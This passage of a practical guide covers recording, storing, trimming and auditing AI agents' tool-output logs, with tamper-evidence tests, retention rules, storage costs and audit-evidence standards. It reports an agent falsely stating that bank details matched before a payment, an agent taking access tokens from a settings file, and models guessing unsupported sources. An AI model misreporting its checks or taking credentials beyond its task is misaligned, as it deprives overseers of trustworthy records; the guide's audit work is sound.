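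Sharif recommends keeping a searchable database for everyday use and a separate append-only copy, and comparing them hourly or daily. Someone other than the agent's operator, such as the compliance team or an outside auditor, should maintain the second copy. This is sensible because it doesn't rely on one administrator's honesty.

### How well Agent Flight Recorder detects changes

Agent Flight Recorder, published in September 2026, combines most of these steps. For each event, it records the proposed action, policy checks, any human approval, what ran and what it returned. It also records the sources the agent used, the software versions and any delegation from another agent. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

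The recorder builds a Merkle tree from each batch of 100 events, hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's result, and sends the new result to a blockchain. A missing batch would break the chain of batch results.

Bindschaedler and colleagues took a log of 10,000 artificial events and tampered with it at ten positions. The table shows how often each version of the recorder detected the tampering.

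| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With blockchain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a different history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later entry depended on it. The Merkle tree caught them because the recorder had already stored the hashes for that batch. These results assume that the forger does not change the stored hashes. A forger who recomputes them presents a different history, as in the last row, which the recorder detected only with a root on the blockchain.

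Recording added a median of about 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible next to a database lookup. Each event took 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. The artificial events were small, so these figures don't indicate how much storage real tool outputs would need.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that recording roots for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed the fees. With one root per 100 events and one event a second, an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history before the next root was recorded. Batches of ten events would reduce this to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

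They also tested whether the structured records were easier to search. A text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured records by field returned only the relevant one. The comparison favors the recorder because its developers wrote the questions, and an ordinary company may have better tools than text search on a plain log.

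Bindschaedler and colleagues don't guarantee a complete log. If an action bypasses the recorder, or the harness drops an event before the recorder receives it, the hashes won't show that anything is missing. If the company loses the stored outputs, the blockchain still holds the root hash, but nobody can recover what the agent read.

### The audit-trail framework and the draft standard

The framework from Ojewale and colleagues, who described the bank with the mortgage chatbot, covers more of a model's life than a session log does. It has one layer for capturing events, one for storing them and one for searching and checking them. It records approvals and exceptions in the same trail as technical changes, so an auditor can see whether someone approved a model before the bank deployed it.

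Their free Python library writes a hash-chained text file and reports the first entry that fails verification. For live requests, it stores hashes, response times and an optional short preview. The framework allows pointers to fuller logs stored elsewhere. A payment company could use the library to find out who approved its agent's instructions, but would need those fuller logs to see what the agent read about Northfield.

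Sharif's format covers individual actions in more detail. For systems that count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, it requires an entry before the agent moves money and expects another afterward. Its August version gives August 2026 as the start of the Act's logging duties, although the EU had postponed them by then.

Sharif published the format as a draft through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not an IETF standard, though people can easily mistake it for one. Anyone can submit a draft, and each version expires after six months. Sharif submitted the first version as an individual in March 2026. By November, according to Shaw, the draft had reached revision 11 and was still an individual submission.

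The IETF has no working group for agent audit trails. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), Kühlewind requested a session to form one, but the IETF declined on July 6. The group would have developed common audit records that connect a user's intent to an agent's permissions and actions across services. In November, Shaw described the effort as not yet a working group. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is another individual draft.

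A different IETF working group, on software identity, has adopted a draft that requires agents' audit records to be tamper-evident. Zhao explains that this draft is also a work in progress and creates no legal duty. A vendor that advertises an "IETF-standard" agent audit trail is therefore claiming too much.

### Saving space without losing anything

Storing every output takes less space than the original log's size suggests, because ordinary compression shrinks the log without losing any data. Sharif gives typical compression ratios of 5:1 to 10:1 for JSON audit data.

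ithiria894's 70 MB session log can serve as a rough example. At 5:1, its 43 MB of tool results would shrink to about 9 MB, and the metadata and tool calls to about 1 MB. Screenshots compress poorly, but logs usually store them as text, which makes them a third larger than the original image files. Storing the image files directly would reduce 22 MB to about 16.5 MB. The total would be about 26 MB, compared with 7.1 MB for the distiller's shortened log. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping the complete version for seven years costs about 4 cents.

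The harness can also store identical outputs only once. If an agent reads an unchanged file five times, the store needs one copy and the log needs five pointers to it. *TraceLite* (2026) found considerable overlap between tool outputs at different steps of coding sessions. Some of that overlap is between outputs that are similar but not identical. To save space on these without losing data, the harness has to store the exact differences. Before a cleanup program deletes a shared copy, it has to check that no other session still points to it.

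TraceLite also removes outputs from before an edit, which saves space but can remove the evidence for the edit.

If a company also strips repeated metadata, it should test the method by restoring the file and comparing its hash with the original's.

Developers sometimes call trimming "lossless" even when it deletes content. *Contextual Memory Virtualisation* (Santoni, 2026) describes "structurally lossless" trimming, which keeps the conversation but removes images and the model's reasoning, and replaces tool results of more than 500 characters with a note of their length. Nobody can recover that material from the trimmed file, but Santoni's system first copies the original session log to immutable storage, and an auditor should ask for that copy.

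### Erasing personal data by destroying a key

Write-once storage makes it hard to honor a valid request to erase personal data. A company can solve this by encrypting each tool output before locking it and keeping the key in a separate system that allows deletion. If it later has to erase the output, it destroys every copy of the key. The encrypted file stays in storage, but nobody can read it.

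An auditor can still verify the log, because the entries in the hash chain haven't changed. Kodathala's gateway erases the encrypted content itself but keeps the log entry, which also leaves the chain intact. The auditor can still see when a lookup happened and which tool the agent used.

Sharif's format handles erasure less neatly, replacing the erased entry with a "tombstone" that gives the reason for deletion. This breaks the chain, so the tombstone also stores the original entry's hash, which the verifier accepts instead. A dishonest operator could replace an inconvenient entry with a tombstone and claim that someone requested erasure. The auditor would see the gap but would have to check the reason elsewhere.

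Deleting a key only works if the company can't calculate it again. Agent Flight Recorder calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so deleting only the event's key isn't enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the company has to destroy or replace the batch key, but their formula derives that key from a master secret, so anyone who still has the secret could recalculate it. Using a separate random key for each output avoids this problem. However, encrypted copies of the same file then differ, so the harness can't store them once unless they share a key.

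Some personal data may remain after the company destroys the key. The agent may have repeated it in a message, or the log may contain an ordinary hash of the erased text, from which someone could guess a phone number. A keyed hash prevents such guessing if the company also destroys the hash key. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether destroying a key satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, what the remaining metadata reveals and the company's retention policy.

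If the harness encrypts the whole Northfield supplier record with one key, deleting that key to erase the bookkeeper's mobile number also erases the evidence of the fraud. Encrypting the contact details and the bank details with separate keys would let the company erase one and keep the other, but the harness would have to separate them when it first stores the record.

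## Deciding which tool outputs to keep, reduce or delete

A harness that encrypts a supplier's bank details and contact details with separate keys needs a rule for telling them apart. A company needs similar rules for everything else its agents read, and keeping all of it is a poor default. NIST, the US standards agency, writes in its draft *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023) that "recording more log data is not necessarily better", and advises organizations to require only what they need. NIST is still working through public comments on the draft, according to its *Log Management* project page.

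### Five questions to ask about an output

1. Has a dispute, incident or investigation begun to which the output might be relevant? If so, keep it unchanged until the matter closes, whatever the other answers are. Deleting it can bring court sanctions, and at this stage nobody knows which outputs will matter.
2. Does a rule require a record of the output, or of the action it supported? If so, keep the required content for the full period, unless another system already does.
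3. Did a consequential action depend on it? If so, keep the exact text for as long as someone might challenge the action, because it may be the only evidence that the agent made a mistake.
4. Can the company fetch identical content again, from a source that keeps old versions? If so, a reference and a hash can replace the text.
5. Does it hold personal data or secrets? If so, remove or separately encrypt those parts. This is rarely a reason to delete the whole output, because the private data and the evidence are often in the same record.

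If every answer is no, the company can delete the output after a waiting period. Thirty days is too short, since in the earlier examples Northfield asked about its money on day 42 and Anthropic found the false police tip after 72 days. A 90-day waiting period would have covered both cases.

The question about disputes comes first because a dispute overrides the normal schedule. NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2006) similarly distinguishes "retention," or routine archiving, from "preservation," which means keeping logs that an organization would normally discard, because they record something of particular interest.

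The questions about disputes and secrets can conflict. If a log under a legal hold contains a working password, the company should change the password, restrict access to the log and leave the log's text unchanged. In other cases, the harness can replace each password, key or access token with a label before it stores the output. If it makes the label with a keyed hash, the same token always gets the same label. In the case where Claude took access tokens from an online map's settings file, matching labels would have shown that the token in its later request came from that file, without exposing it.

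### Which actions are consequential

FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, has a list of actions that could serve as a starting point. Its *Audit and Accountability* requires irrefutable evidence of who performed actions that include, at a minimum, adding, modifying, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. This includes actions a program took on a person's behalf.

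The list is too broad for this purpose, since every tool output is data the agent received. A more useful test is whether the action made a change outside the agent's own working files that the company can't easily undo. Payments, messages to customers, rejected job applications and changes to a live database pass this test, while a draft the agent saves in its own folder doesn't.

Deciding which outputs an action depended on is harder, because anything in a language model's context window might have influenced the action. A trimming program therefore shouldn't select outputs on that basis. Deciding session by session is safer. If an agent took a consequential action, the company keeps every output from that session, either as text or as a reference it can use to recover the text.

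A harness can apply this rule automatically because it has a record of which tools can pay, send or delete. The exception is the command line, which can do almost anything. The company has to either treat every session with an unrestricted command line as consequential or limit what the commands can access.

### What to keep for each type of output

The table applies the questions to seven common types of output, assuming that no dispute has begun and no rule requires the record.

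| Output | Can the company get identical content later? | Keep after a consequential action | Keep in other sessions after the waiting period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File read | Yes, if version control has the version the agent read | Version reference and hash, or full text | Nothing |
| Command result | Rarely, because it reflects the machine at that moment | Full text | First and last lines |
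| Database query | Only if the database can answer for a past date | Query and the rows it returned | Query |
| Web page | Rarely, because sites change | Text the agent received | Address and date |
| Screenshot | No | Original image | Nothing |
| Payment confirmation | Perhaps, from the bank | Full text | Doesn't apply, because a payment is consequential |
| Subagent report | No, because a second run may differ | Report and the subagent's own log | Report |

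The two logs in the last row need the same retention period, but they don't always get it. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the documentation for a program that collects Claude Code transcripts, describes a first pass over 41 session folders. In 12 of them, the main transcript was gone but all the subagent files remained. An auditor with one of those 12 folders could see what the subagents found, but not what the main agent did with it.

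### Is a file read safe to drop because the file is still on disk?

ithiria894 argues that Claude can reread a file in 50 milliseconds, so storing 28 MB of file contents "that haven't changed" is pure waste. That is reasonable for unchanged files, but a coding agent's main job is to change files.

Deleting the output of a file read from the log is safe only if the log identifies the exact version the agent read and the company can recover that version. Suppose an agent reads a settings file that allows payments of up to $50,000 and approves a payment of $20,000. A shell command then lowers the limit to $5,000. An auditor who opens the file on disk will see the $5,000 limit and conclude that the agent ignored it.

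Claude Code's session file records the name of the code branch, but this doesn't identify which version of a file the agent read, because a branch's contents change with every commit (a saved version of the code). A commit ID would identify the version only if the file had no uncommitted changes when the agent read it. Agents often read files between their own edits, when no commit matches what they read.

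Automatic backups can supply only some of the missing information. Much like Claude Code's snapshots, file checkpointing in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents misses changes made through shell commands. Anthropic says it also doesn't track edits by subagents. In the payment example, checkpointing would probably have no copy of the file with the $50,000 limit.

When the agent reads a file, the harness can decide whether to save the text or only a reference to it. The version-control system Git identifies each stored file by a hash of its contents, so the harness can quickly check whether Git already has that exact version. If so, the harness saves the commit ID, the path and which lines the agent read. Otherwise, it saves the text.

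File reads made up 28 of the 43 MB of tool results in ithiria894's session. If most of the files were in Git, replacing their contents in the log with references to the Git versions would save most of that space and lose nothing. The company would still have to keep the Git repository as long as the log, and occasionally fetch a few old versions to check that the references work.

### What storage costs

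A firm whose agents run 200 sessions a day, 250 days a year, with a 70 MB log for each session, would produce 14 GB of logs a day and 3.5 TB a year. Over six years, the period for which a broker-dealer must keep its blotters, that would total 21 TB.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage in a single region at $0.000027397 per gibibyte per hour, or about 2 cents a month. Archive storage, for data that people rarely read, costs about 0.12 cents a month. A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte, so 21 TB is about 19,560 gibibytes. The table gives the monthly cost once the firm has six years of logs.

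| What the firm stores | Standard storage | Archive storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full logs, 21 TB | $391 | $23 |
| Logs cut by 90%, 2.1 TB | $39 | $2 |

In standard storage, trimming saves $352 a month, or about $4,200 a year. But the firm would save more by moving the full logs to archive storage, where they cost less than the trimmed logs do in standard storage. This is also true at the Amazon rates in *S3 cost calculator* (Priyanka, 2026), where the full logs would cost about $450 a month in standard storage and $19 in the cheapest archive.

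The estimate is probably too high for most firms. Willison's entire collection of Claude Code logs was 379 MB, and ithiria894's other two examples were 17 MB and 465 KB. Trimming also doesn't reliably save 90%. The 17 MB log shrank by 98%, but the 465 KB log, which was mostly conversation, shrank by only 31%.

Google Cloud also charges 5 cents per gibibyte to read archived data, which is a third of a cent for one session but about $980 for all 21 TB. Downloading it outside Google's network can add up to 12 cents per gibibyte. Google Cloud bills for at least a year of storage, even if the customer deletes the data sooner. Recomputing checksums to confirm that nothing has changed costs $0.004 per gigabyte, according to AWS's *Amazon S3*, or about $78 for the whole archive.

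Splitting logs into many small files can cost more than storing them. In an example from Priyanka, a company pays $750 to move 15 million small log files into Amazon's cheapest archive. If the firm in this example saved 1,000 tool outputs per session as separate files, it would write 50 million files a year. Google Cloud charges 5 cents per 1,000 writes to archive storage, so those writes would cost $2,500 a year, about nine times the cost of storing the full logs there. Bundling each session's outputs into one file would reduce the charge to $2.50 a year.

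The sum also leaves out people's time and risk, which are likely to cost far more than the disks:

- Access control: someone has to decide who may read the full logs, approve requests and review who opened what.
- Search: staff need an index to find the right session without retrieving the whole archive.
- Legal review: in a lawsuit, lawyers may have to check logs for confidential material before handing them over. At an assumed $200 an hour, the $4,200 a year that trimming saves would pay for 21 hours. The experts who labeled the Who&When failures took 27 minutes on each, and at that pace 21 hours would cover 47 of the firm's 50,000 sessions a year.
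- Breach exposure: a thief who copies the archive gets everything the agents read for six years. The harm depends on what the outputs contain, since one working password can be worth more to a thief than gigabytes of test results.

Trimming reduces the last two drawbacks, which is a better reason to trim than saving disk space. But removing just the secrets and unneeded personal data also reduces them, and does much less damage to the evidence.

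### Three policies compared

| Policy | Storage per month | Privacy | Value as evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything in everyday storage | $391 | Worst, because everyone who uses the logs can see every output | High |
| Keep the full record in an archive and a working copy for everyday use | $63 | Better, because few people need the archive, but the company has two copies to protect and erase | High, if retrieval works |
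| Keep only the working copy | $39 | Best, though the agent's messages may repeat private details | Low for questions about why the agent acted |

Keeping the full record as well as the working copy costs this firm an extra $24 a month. That is a small price for sessions in which an agent took a consequential action, such as paying someone or rejecting a job applicant. For other sessions, the working copy is usually enough once the waiting period is over. Keeping everything in everyday storage makes sense mainly for a company with so few logs that a separate archive isn't worth the effort.

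NIST's guidance partly supports keeping only the working copy. The 2006 guide describes organizations that put only the log entries of interest into long-term storage. In the 2023 draft, NIST writes that in many environments, original logs need to be preserved only if they may be needed as evidence. But both guides are about computer security logs, which consist largely of routine events such as logins, and an engineer can often tell in advance which fields of a login record will matter. An engineer couldn't have known in advance that the middle of Northfield's supplier record would matter. The log of an agent that pays invoices may also always be needed as evidence.

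### Store first, shorten second

A US Defense Department security requirement lets a log server summarize records for analysts, but prohibits it from changing the originals or their chronological order. Records altered this way are "no longer usable for forensic analysis", according to STIG Viewer's *The Central Log Server must be configured to perform audit reduction* (2024). The requirement is rated low severity. NIST defines log reduction as creating a new, smaller log, and notes that leaving the original unaltered supports its use as evidence.

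For an agent's log, this leads to a fixed order of operations:

1. The harness saves each tool output in full and computes its hash.
2. A program reads the output back from storage and checks that the hash matches.
3. The trimming program shortens a separate copy.
4. It records what it removed, when, and by which rule.
5. Before any program deletes an original, it checks a list of legal holds.

Developers who use Anthropic's toolkit can copy transcripts to outside storage, such as Amazon S3, with the adapter described in Anthropic's *Persist sessions to external storage*. Anthropic presents the adapter mainly as a way to resume sessions on other machines, so a company that wants an audit trail has to lock the copies and set their retention period itself.

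The record of a removal can replace the bare placeholder. For line 6 of the Northfield log, it might read, "Supplier record removed, 6,200 characters. Rule: database outputs older than 10 turns, version 3. Removed March 4, 10:42. Original in archive file 118." It would also include the hash. A reader then knows that something is missing, how much, and where to find it. A second tool from ithiria894 removes only images and leaves "[image redacted]" in place of each screenshot. In one run it removed 47 images, about 25 MB, and a reader couldn't tell the removed images apart.

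When a legal hold begins, the company has to stop age-based deletion, trimming of stored histories and cleanup of the archive. It can easily miss one of these because the lawyer's letter goes to the legal department, while Claude Code's deletion timer may be running on a developer's laptop. NIST's 2023 draft advises organizations to plan how they would carry out a preservation order and to test their safeguards against unauthorized deletion. A simple test is to place a hold on a dummy session, wait until after its deletion date, and check that the session still exists.

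The company also has to find the sessions the hold covers. Northfield's name may appear only in tool outputs, so staff need to search the full record. If they can't, the company should suspend deletion for every session of the agent that pays invoices. Tarleton State University's *AU-11*, a typical local policy, requires staff to keep logs associated with a known incident until the incident is closed. After that, the normal schedule can resume.

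### Failures and their signs

The session distiller's most serious bug applied the wrong rule to parallel tool calls. If Claude ran a test suite, asked a subagent for a report and read a file in one message, version 2 would have treated all three outputs as file reads.

| Output | Correct rule | Rule the distiller applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test results | Keep the last 8 lines | Remove everything |
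| Subagent report | Keep 600 characters | Remove everything |
| File read | Remove everything | Remove everything |

ithiria894 discovered the bug by having an AI agent play the part of a senior engineer and review the design. The sign of this bug is a shell command with no output left, where the rule should have kept a few lines. If the distiller had recorded the rule it applied to each output, a program could have found every such mismatch.

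The same review found that the distiller had deleted 164 messages containing calls to tools such as a browser controller, but kept the calls' outputs. An output whose ID matches no call is a sign of this error. The distiller also failed to copy the details of clicks and typed text, which left only empty notes for those actions, and then deleted the notes.

Summaries can fail less visibly. OpenAI's archived tutorial includes a second sample class, which summarizes older turns, and its code has several weaknesses:

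- It cuts each tool output to its first 600 characters before the model summarizes it. Northfield's account number is in the middle of a 6,200-character record, so the model would never see it, and no summary could mention the mismatch.
- If the developer forgets to connect a summarizing model, the class still deletes the older turns and puts "Summary unavailable." in their place.
- It labels any item without a stated role as a user's message. In the tutorial's own printed history, an empty block of the model's reasoning appears under the user's name.
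- It can lose a whole turn. With the tutorial's settings, a fifth user message makes the class summarize turns 1 to 3 and keep the last two. If a sixth message arrives while the model is writing the summary, the class keeps turns 5 and 6, and turn 4 is in neither place. The class still labels the summary as covering everything before turn 5.

Scheduled deletion can also go unnoticed for a long time. Claude Code keeps a separate history of the user's prompts, with session IDs. Apache SkyWalking reports that 330 of the 345 sessions in one such history no longer had a transcript. Comparing the history with the remaining transcripts each week would show a company how many it was losing.

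A company can catch most of these failures before they affect real logs. Its staff can plant a different code word at the beginning, middle and end of each type of output, send some of the calls in parallel, and run the trimming program. They then check that the working copy is missing only the code words that should be removed under the rules, and that the archive still has all of them. They need to repeat the test after every update to the harness.

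## Checking a log that has already been shortened

An auditor who arrives months after the trimming can't plant code words in the original outputs, because those outputs no longer exist. The auditor has only the shortened file, the company's explanation of it, and whatever records other systems kept. Auditing standards have no rules specifically for trimmed agent logs, but they cover incomplete records and records a company has altered.

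### What makes evidence reliable

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* governs evidence in audits of US public companies, and internal auditors can also apply its tests. Under the standard, more evidence of the same type can't compensate for poor quality. If a thousand trimmed logs each contain the line "Details match", the auditor still has only the agent's claim that the details matched.

Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company than from inside it, and when the auditor obtains it directly. Original documents are more reliable than converted copies, whose reliability depends on the controls over converting and keeping them. For the Northfield payment, a statement the auditor gets directly from the bank would therefore be more reliable than the agent's log, and an untouched log would be more reliable than a trimmed one.

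Much of an agent's log is information the company produced itself. An auditor who uses such information should test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, and should also judge whether it is detailed enough for the purpose. The trimmed Northfield log is incomplete, even if everything left in it is accurate.

### Tool outputs that came from outside the company

Paragraph .10A of the standard covers electronic information that a company received from an outside source and gave to the auditor, such as purchase orders and shipping documents. It applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so calendar-year companies are covered from 2026 onward. The auditor should find out where the information came from and what the company did to it. The auditor then either tests whether the company modified it, or tests the controls over receiving, keeping and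 processing it.

According to the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), an auditor can test for modification by comparing the company's version with what the company originally received, or with information obtained directly from the source. Changing a date from European to US format may do no harm, but deleting key data, such as customer details, a transaction amount or the account number in a payment record, can make the information less reliable even if the deletion was an accident.

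The PCAOB's staff guidance *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (October 2025) describes a company that receives a daily feed of customer payments from its bank. The company's accounting system converts the feed into its own format, so the auditor has to test it. The auditor can either compare a selection of payments with the bank statements, which the auditor has already found reliable, or test the controls over the feed. An auditor could check the tool outputs in an agent's log in the same two ways.

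The auditor can skip this separate test if there is "no more than a remote possibility" that someone has modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable, according to the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). That exception does not help when a program has cut the data the auditor needs.

Whether paragraph .10A applies to a tool output depends on where its content came from. The invoice on line 4 of the Northfield log came from outside the company, as did the payment confirmation on line 9 if the bank issued it. The supplier record on line 6 came from the company's own database, so the tests for company-produced information fit it better, even if Northfield originally supplied the account number.

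The boundary between company-produced and external information isn't sharp. A commenter told the PCAOB that companies often move and process external information until it is effectively their own, and the PCAOB used a general description instead of listing specific types. The agent's messages and any compaction summaries are best treated as company-produced, because the company's agent generated them while working. If an outside vendor runs the agent, the PCAOB's separate standard on service organizations may apply.

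### What shortened the log, when and by which rule

The auditor should first ask the company which program shortened the log, which version and settings it used, when it ran, and whether a person or the harness started it. Under AS 1105, answers from employees aren't sufficient evidence on their own, so the auditor then checks them against the log.

Compaction leaves a marker in a Claude Code log that records whether it was automatic or manual and how many tokens the context held beforehand, according to Claude's post on the file format, *claude code session continuation* (2026). In the post's example, an automatic compaction began at 167,219 tokens. If the part of the file before such a marker contained only 20,000 tokens of text, another program might have trimmed it too, although images and the harness's own instructions also count toward the total.

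The summary comes right after the marker, and Claude Code stores it as a user message. An example in *claude session file schema* begins, "This session is being continued from a previous conversation that ran out of context." A separate field identifies the message as a summary. An auditor who extracts user messages without checking that field could mistake the model's summary for the user's instructions.

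Old copies of OpenClaw's settings file may show which pruning rule applied on a given date. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, located these copies by comparing disk images taken before and after each action. They studied a version from February 2026 that kept its transcripts in text files, but OpenClaw's later documentation describes a database, so the auditor needs to know which version the company used before concluding that a file is missing.

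### Signs of missing entries

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, recommends simple tests for incomplete data. Its *Assessing Data Reliability* suggests looking for missing values, gaps in dates, dates in an illogical order, and records in one table that have no match in another. A short program can run similar tests on the IDs, timestamps and links in an agent's log.

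| Sign | Possible harmless cause | What to check next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool call without an output | The session crashed or the user interrupted it | Whether the other system completed the action |
| Output without a call | The call is in an earlier file | Earlier files and the trimming program's backup |
| Link to a message that isn't in the file | The user resumed the session in a new file | The earlier file |
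| Long gap in time | A slow tool, or a user who was away | Activity on other systems during the gap |
| Summary marker | Ordinary compaction | Whether the original messages are still above the marker |

Claude Code starts a new chain of links at a compaction marker, so a missing link needs an explanation only if it occurs somewhere else.

A log can pass the tests on IDs, links and times and still lack the evidence an auditor needs. The trimming program in the Northfield example replaced the text of each output but left its line in place, so every call still has an output line and every link works. The auditor also has to search for placeholders and for long outputs that all stop at the same length.

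Comparing one session with another is less reliable. Gruber and Hilgert warn that identical requests to an agent can leave different traces. If a supplier lookup appears in the logs of 99 sessions but not in the hundredth, someone may have deleted the entry, or the agent may have skipped the step.

### Backups and other copies

The auditor should check the rest of the log entry before treating an output as lost. According to Apache SkyWalking, Claude Code can store a long tool result twice, with a shorter version in the message and a fuller one in a separate field. A trimming program might cut one and leave the other. If both survive, the auditor should keep both, because the model may have received only the shorter one.

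The next places to look are the trimming program's backup folder, the company's archive, the logs of any subagents, and ordinary backups of the computer that ran the agent. Gruber and Hilgert also found that OpenClaw kept files from users in a separate folder from the transcript. If an employee had sent the Northfield invoice to the agent as an image, the original might still be there. OpenClaw also wrote temporary runtime logs outside its main folder, so a copy of that folder would miss them.

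The model's provider may still have the text the harness sent to the model, including tool outputs. The auditor should ask for it early, since Anthropic, for example, normally keeps commercial customers' data for only 30 days. Claude Code's optional telemetry is less useful because it adds only measurements.

If a full copy turns up, the auditor should work from it and check that every entry the trimming program was supposed to leave unchanged is identical in both versions. A difference would mean that someone edited the log as well as shortening it, or that the program has a bug.

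The auditor should also compare what is missing with the company's retention policy. The PCAOB's *AS 2810* lists electronic evidence that is missing, inconsistent with that policy, among the matters that might affect an auditor's assessment of fraud risk. The loss of one log means little if the company deletes all session logs after 30 days. But if the company keeps them for seven years and only the Northfield log is gone, the auditor has a reason to investigate.

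### Comparing the agent's account with other records

The trimmed Northfield log supports the finding that the company made a payment, and the bank statement can confirm that the money left and where it went.

The log doesn't support the finding that the agent checked the bank details, because the two outputs it was supposed to compare are gone. Other records might fill part of the gap:

| Record | What it could add | What would still be unknown |
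| --- | --- | --- |
| Email server | The original invoice, with the account ending 7720 | Whether the agent read that part of it |
| Supplier database's history or a backup | The account on file on the payment date, ending 3158 | Whether the lookup returned the full record |
| Database server's query log | That the agent's lookup reached the database | What the agent did with the answer |
| Version control | The agent's instructions and payment code on that date | Whether the agent followed the instructions |
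| Earlier bank statements | Past payments to Northfield's account ending 3158 | Whether Northfield had since changed banks |

With the first two records, the auditor can establish that the details did not match, so the agent's statement was false. The auditor still can't tell whether the agent misread the supplier record, received an incomplete version of it, or never compared the numbers.

If the database has no history, the auditor can write to Northfield and ask which account it was using. AS 1105 calls this kind of direct written reply a confirmation. The auditor should not take the contact details from the disputed invoice, because whoever changed the account number may have changed those too. Northfield's reply would not show which account the company had on file.

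An auditor may want to fill the remaining gap with the most likely explanation, and AI models readily do this. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 64 cases from the saved logs of a simulated banking agent. In one case, the agent read a bill, paid the account number on it, and cited its source only as "in-3". The researchers withheld the table linking such labels to records, so nobody could establish from the evidence supplied that "in-3" meant the bill.

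In 28 cases, the question couldn't be answered without the table. Claude Sonnet, one of the models, still named a source in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers were correct. Yun and colleagues count even the correct answers as unsupported, because they were guesses. Both models gave more supported answers when they had the table. A company that has a model review its trimmed logs should therefore require the model to cite the log entry behind each finding, and should check that the entry exists.

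The study also required a number's source to appear in the log before the action that used the number. In the banking example, the payment system's reply repeated the account number, but it came after the payment request, so the agent couldn't have got the number there. In the trimmed Northfield log, 7720 first appears in the payment request. An auditor with only that log can't show that the number came from the invoice.

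### Testing a sample

When an agent has paid thousands of invoices, the company needs to check more than one payment. If the bank records and the supplier database's history are available electronically, a program can compare every account paid with the account on file on the day of payment. AS 1105 allows auditors to test all the items when they can automate the procedure effectively. Trimming the agent's log doesn't affect this test because the test doesn't use the log.

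If checking a payment means finding old emails or writing to suppliers, the auditor can usually test only some of the payments. One option is to pick the riskiest, such as large payments or payments to suppliers whose bank details recently changed. This is a good way to find fraud, but under AS 1105 the auditor can't project the results to the payments left out.

An auditor can estimate the error rate from a random sample of payments. If 5% of all payments had gone to the wrong account, a random sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.95^60). Finding no errors in the sample is therefore fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero.

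The auditor should draw this sample from all the payments on the bank statements, not just those whose tool outputs survive, because the surviving outputs may be mostly recent or mostly short. GAO also recommends choosing which records to start from according to the concern. Starting from the bank statements and looking for matching logs can reveal sessions that have disappeared. If the concern is that the agent reported payments it never made, the auditor can start from the logs and look for the bank entries.

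### Graded conclusions and how to report them

The same log can be good enough for one question and useless for another. In a 2017 report on duty-free cigarettes, GAO found export data reliable enough to review how stores filed their reports, but not to state the value or quantity of cigarettes sold. An auditor with a shortened agent log can likewise give each question its own grade. For Northfield, suppose the auditor has checked the log for edits and has obtained the original invoice and the supplier database's history:

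| Question | Grade | Possible wording in the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which account did the agent ask the payment system to pay? | Sufficient for this question | "The log contains the complete payment request, to the account ending 7720. The removal of tool outputs does not affect this finding." |
| Did the bank details match? | Sufficient only with corroboration | "The log no longer contains the bank details. The original invoice and the supplier database's history show that they did not match." |
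| Did the agent compare the account numbers before it paid? | Insufficient | "The agent stated that the details matched. The outputs needed to test whether it compared them are missing, and no other copy was found. No conclusion is possible." |

"Insufficient" leaves open whether the agent made the check. GAO similarly separates data that are not reliable enough, because tests found too many errors, from data of "undetermined reliability", a label it may apply when the original computer files have been deleted. Still, if the company tells its auditor that the agent compares bank details before every payment, the auditor needs evidence beyond the log before relying on that control.

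The audit report should explain what is missing, which rule removed it (if known), what other records the auditor tried, and which findings are affected. GAO advises putting a limitation next to any result that readers might otherwise misinterpret. It also suggests less precise wording where data are incomplete. An auditor who found 14 wrong payments but couldn't check every month should write "at least 14".

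Auditors follow stricter rules when giving an opinion on a company's financial statements. One unverifiable payment of $18,400 would rarely matter to a public company's accounts, but it could matter if most of the company's payments were unverifiable. Under PCAOB rules, the auditor should first seek further evidence. If there still isn't enough to judge the financial statements as a whole, the auditor should give a qualified opinion, which approves them with a stated exception, or a disclaimer, which gives no opinion.

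The PCAOB's *AS 3105* also requires the exception in a qualified opinion to concern the possible effects on the financial statements, so "except for the missing agent logs" would be unacceptable. The auditor would have to write something closer to "except for the effects of any adjustments that the missing payment records might have shown to be necessary". If restrictions imposed by the company significantly limited the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.
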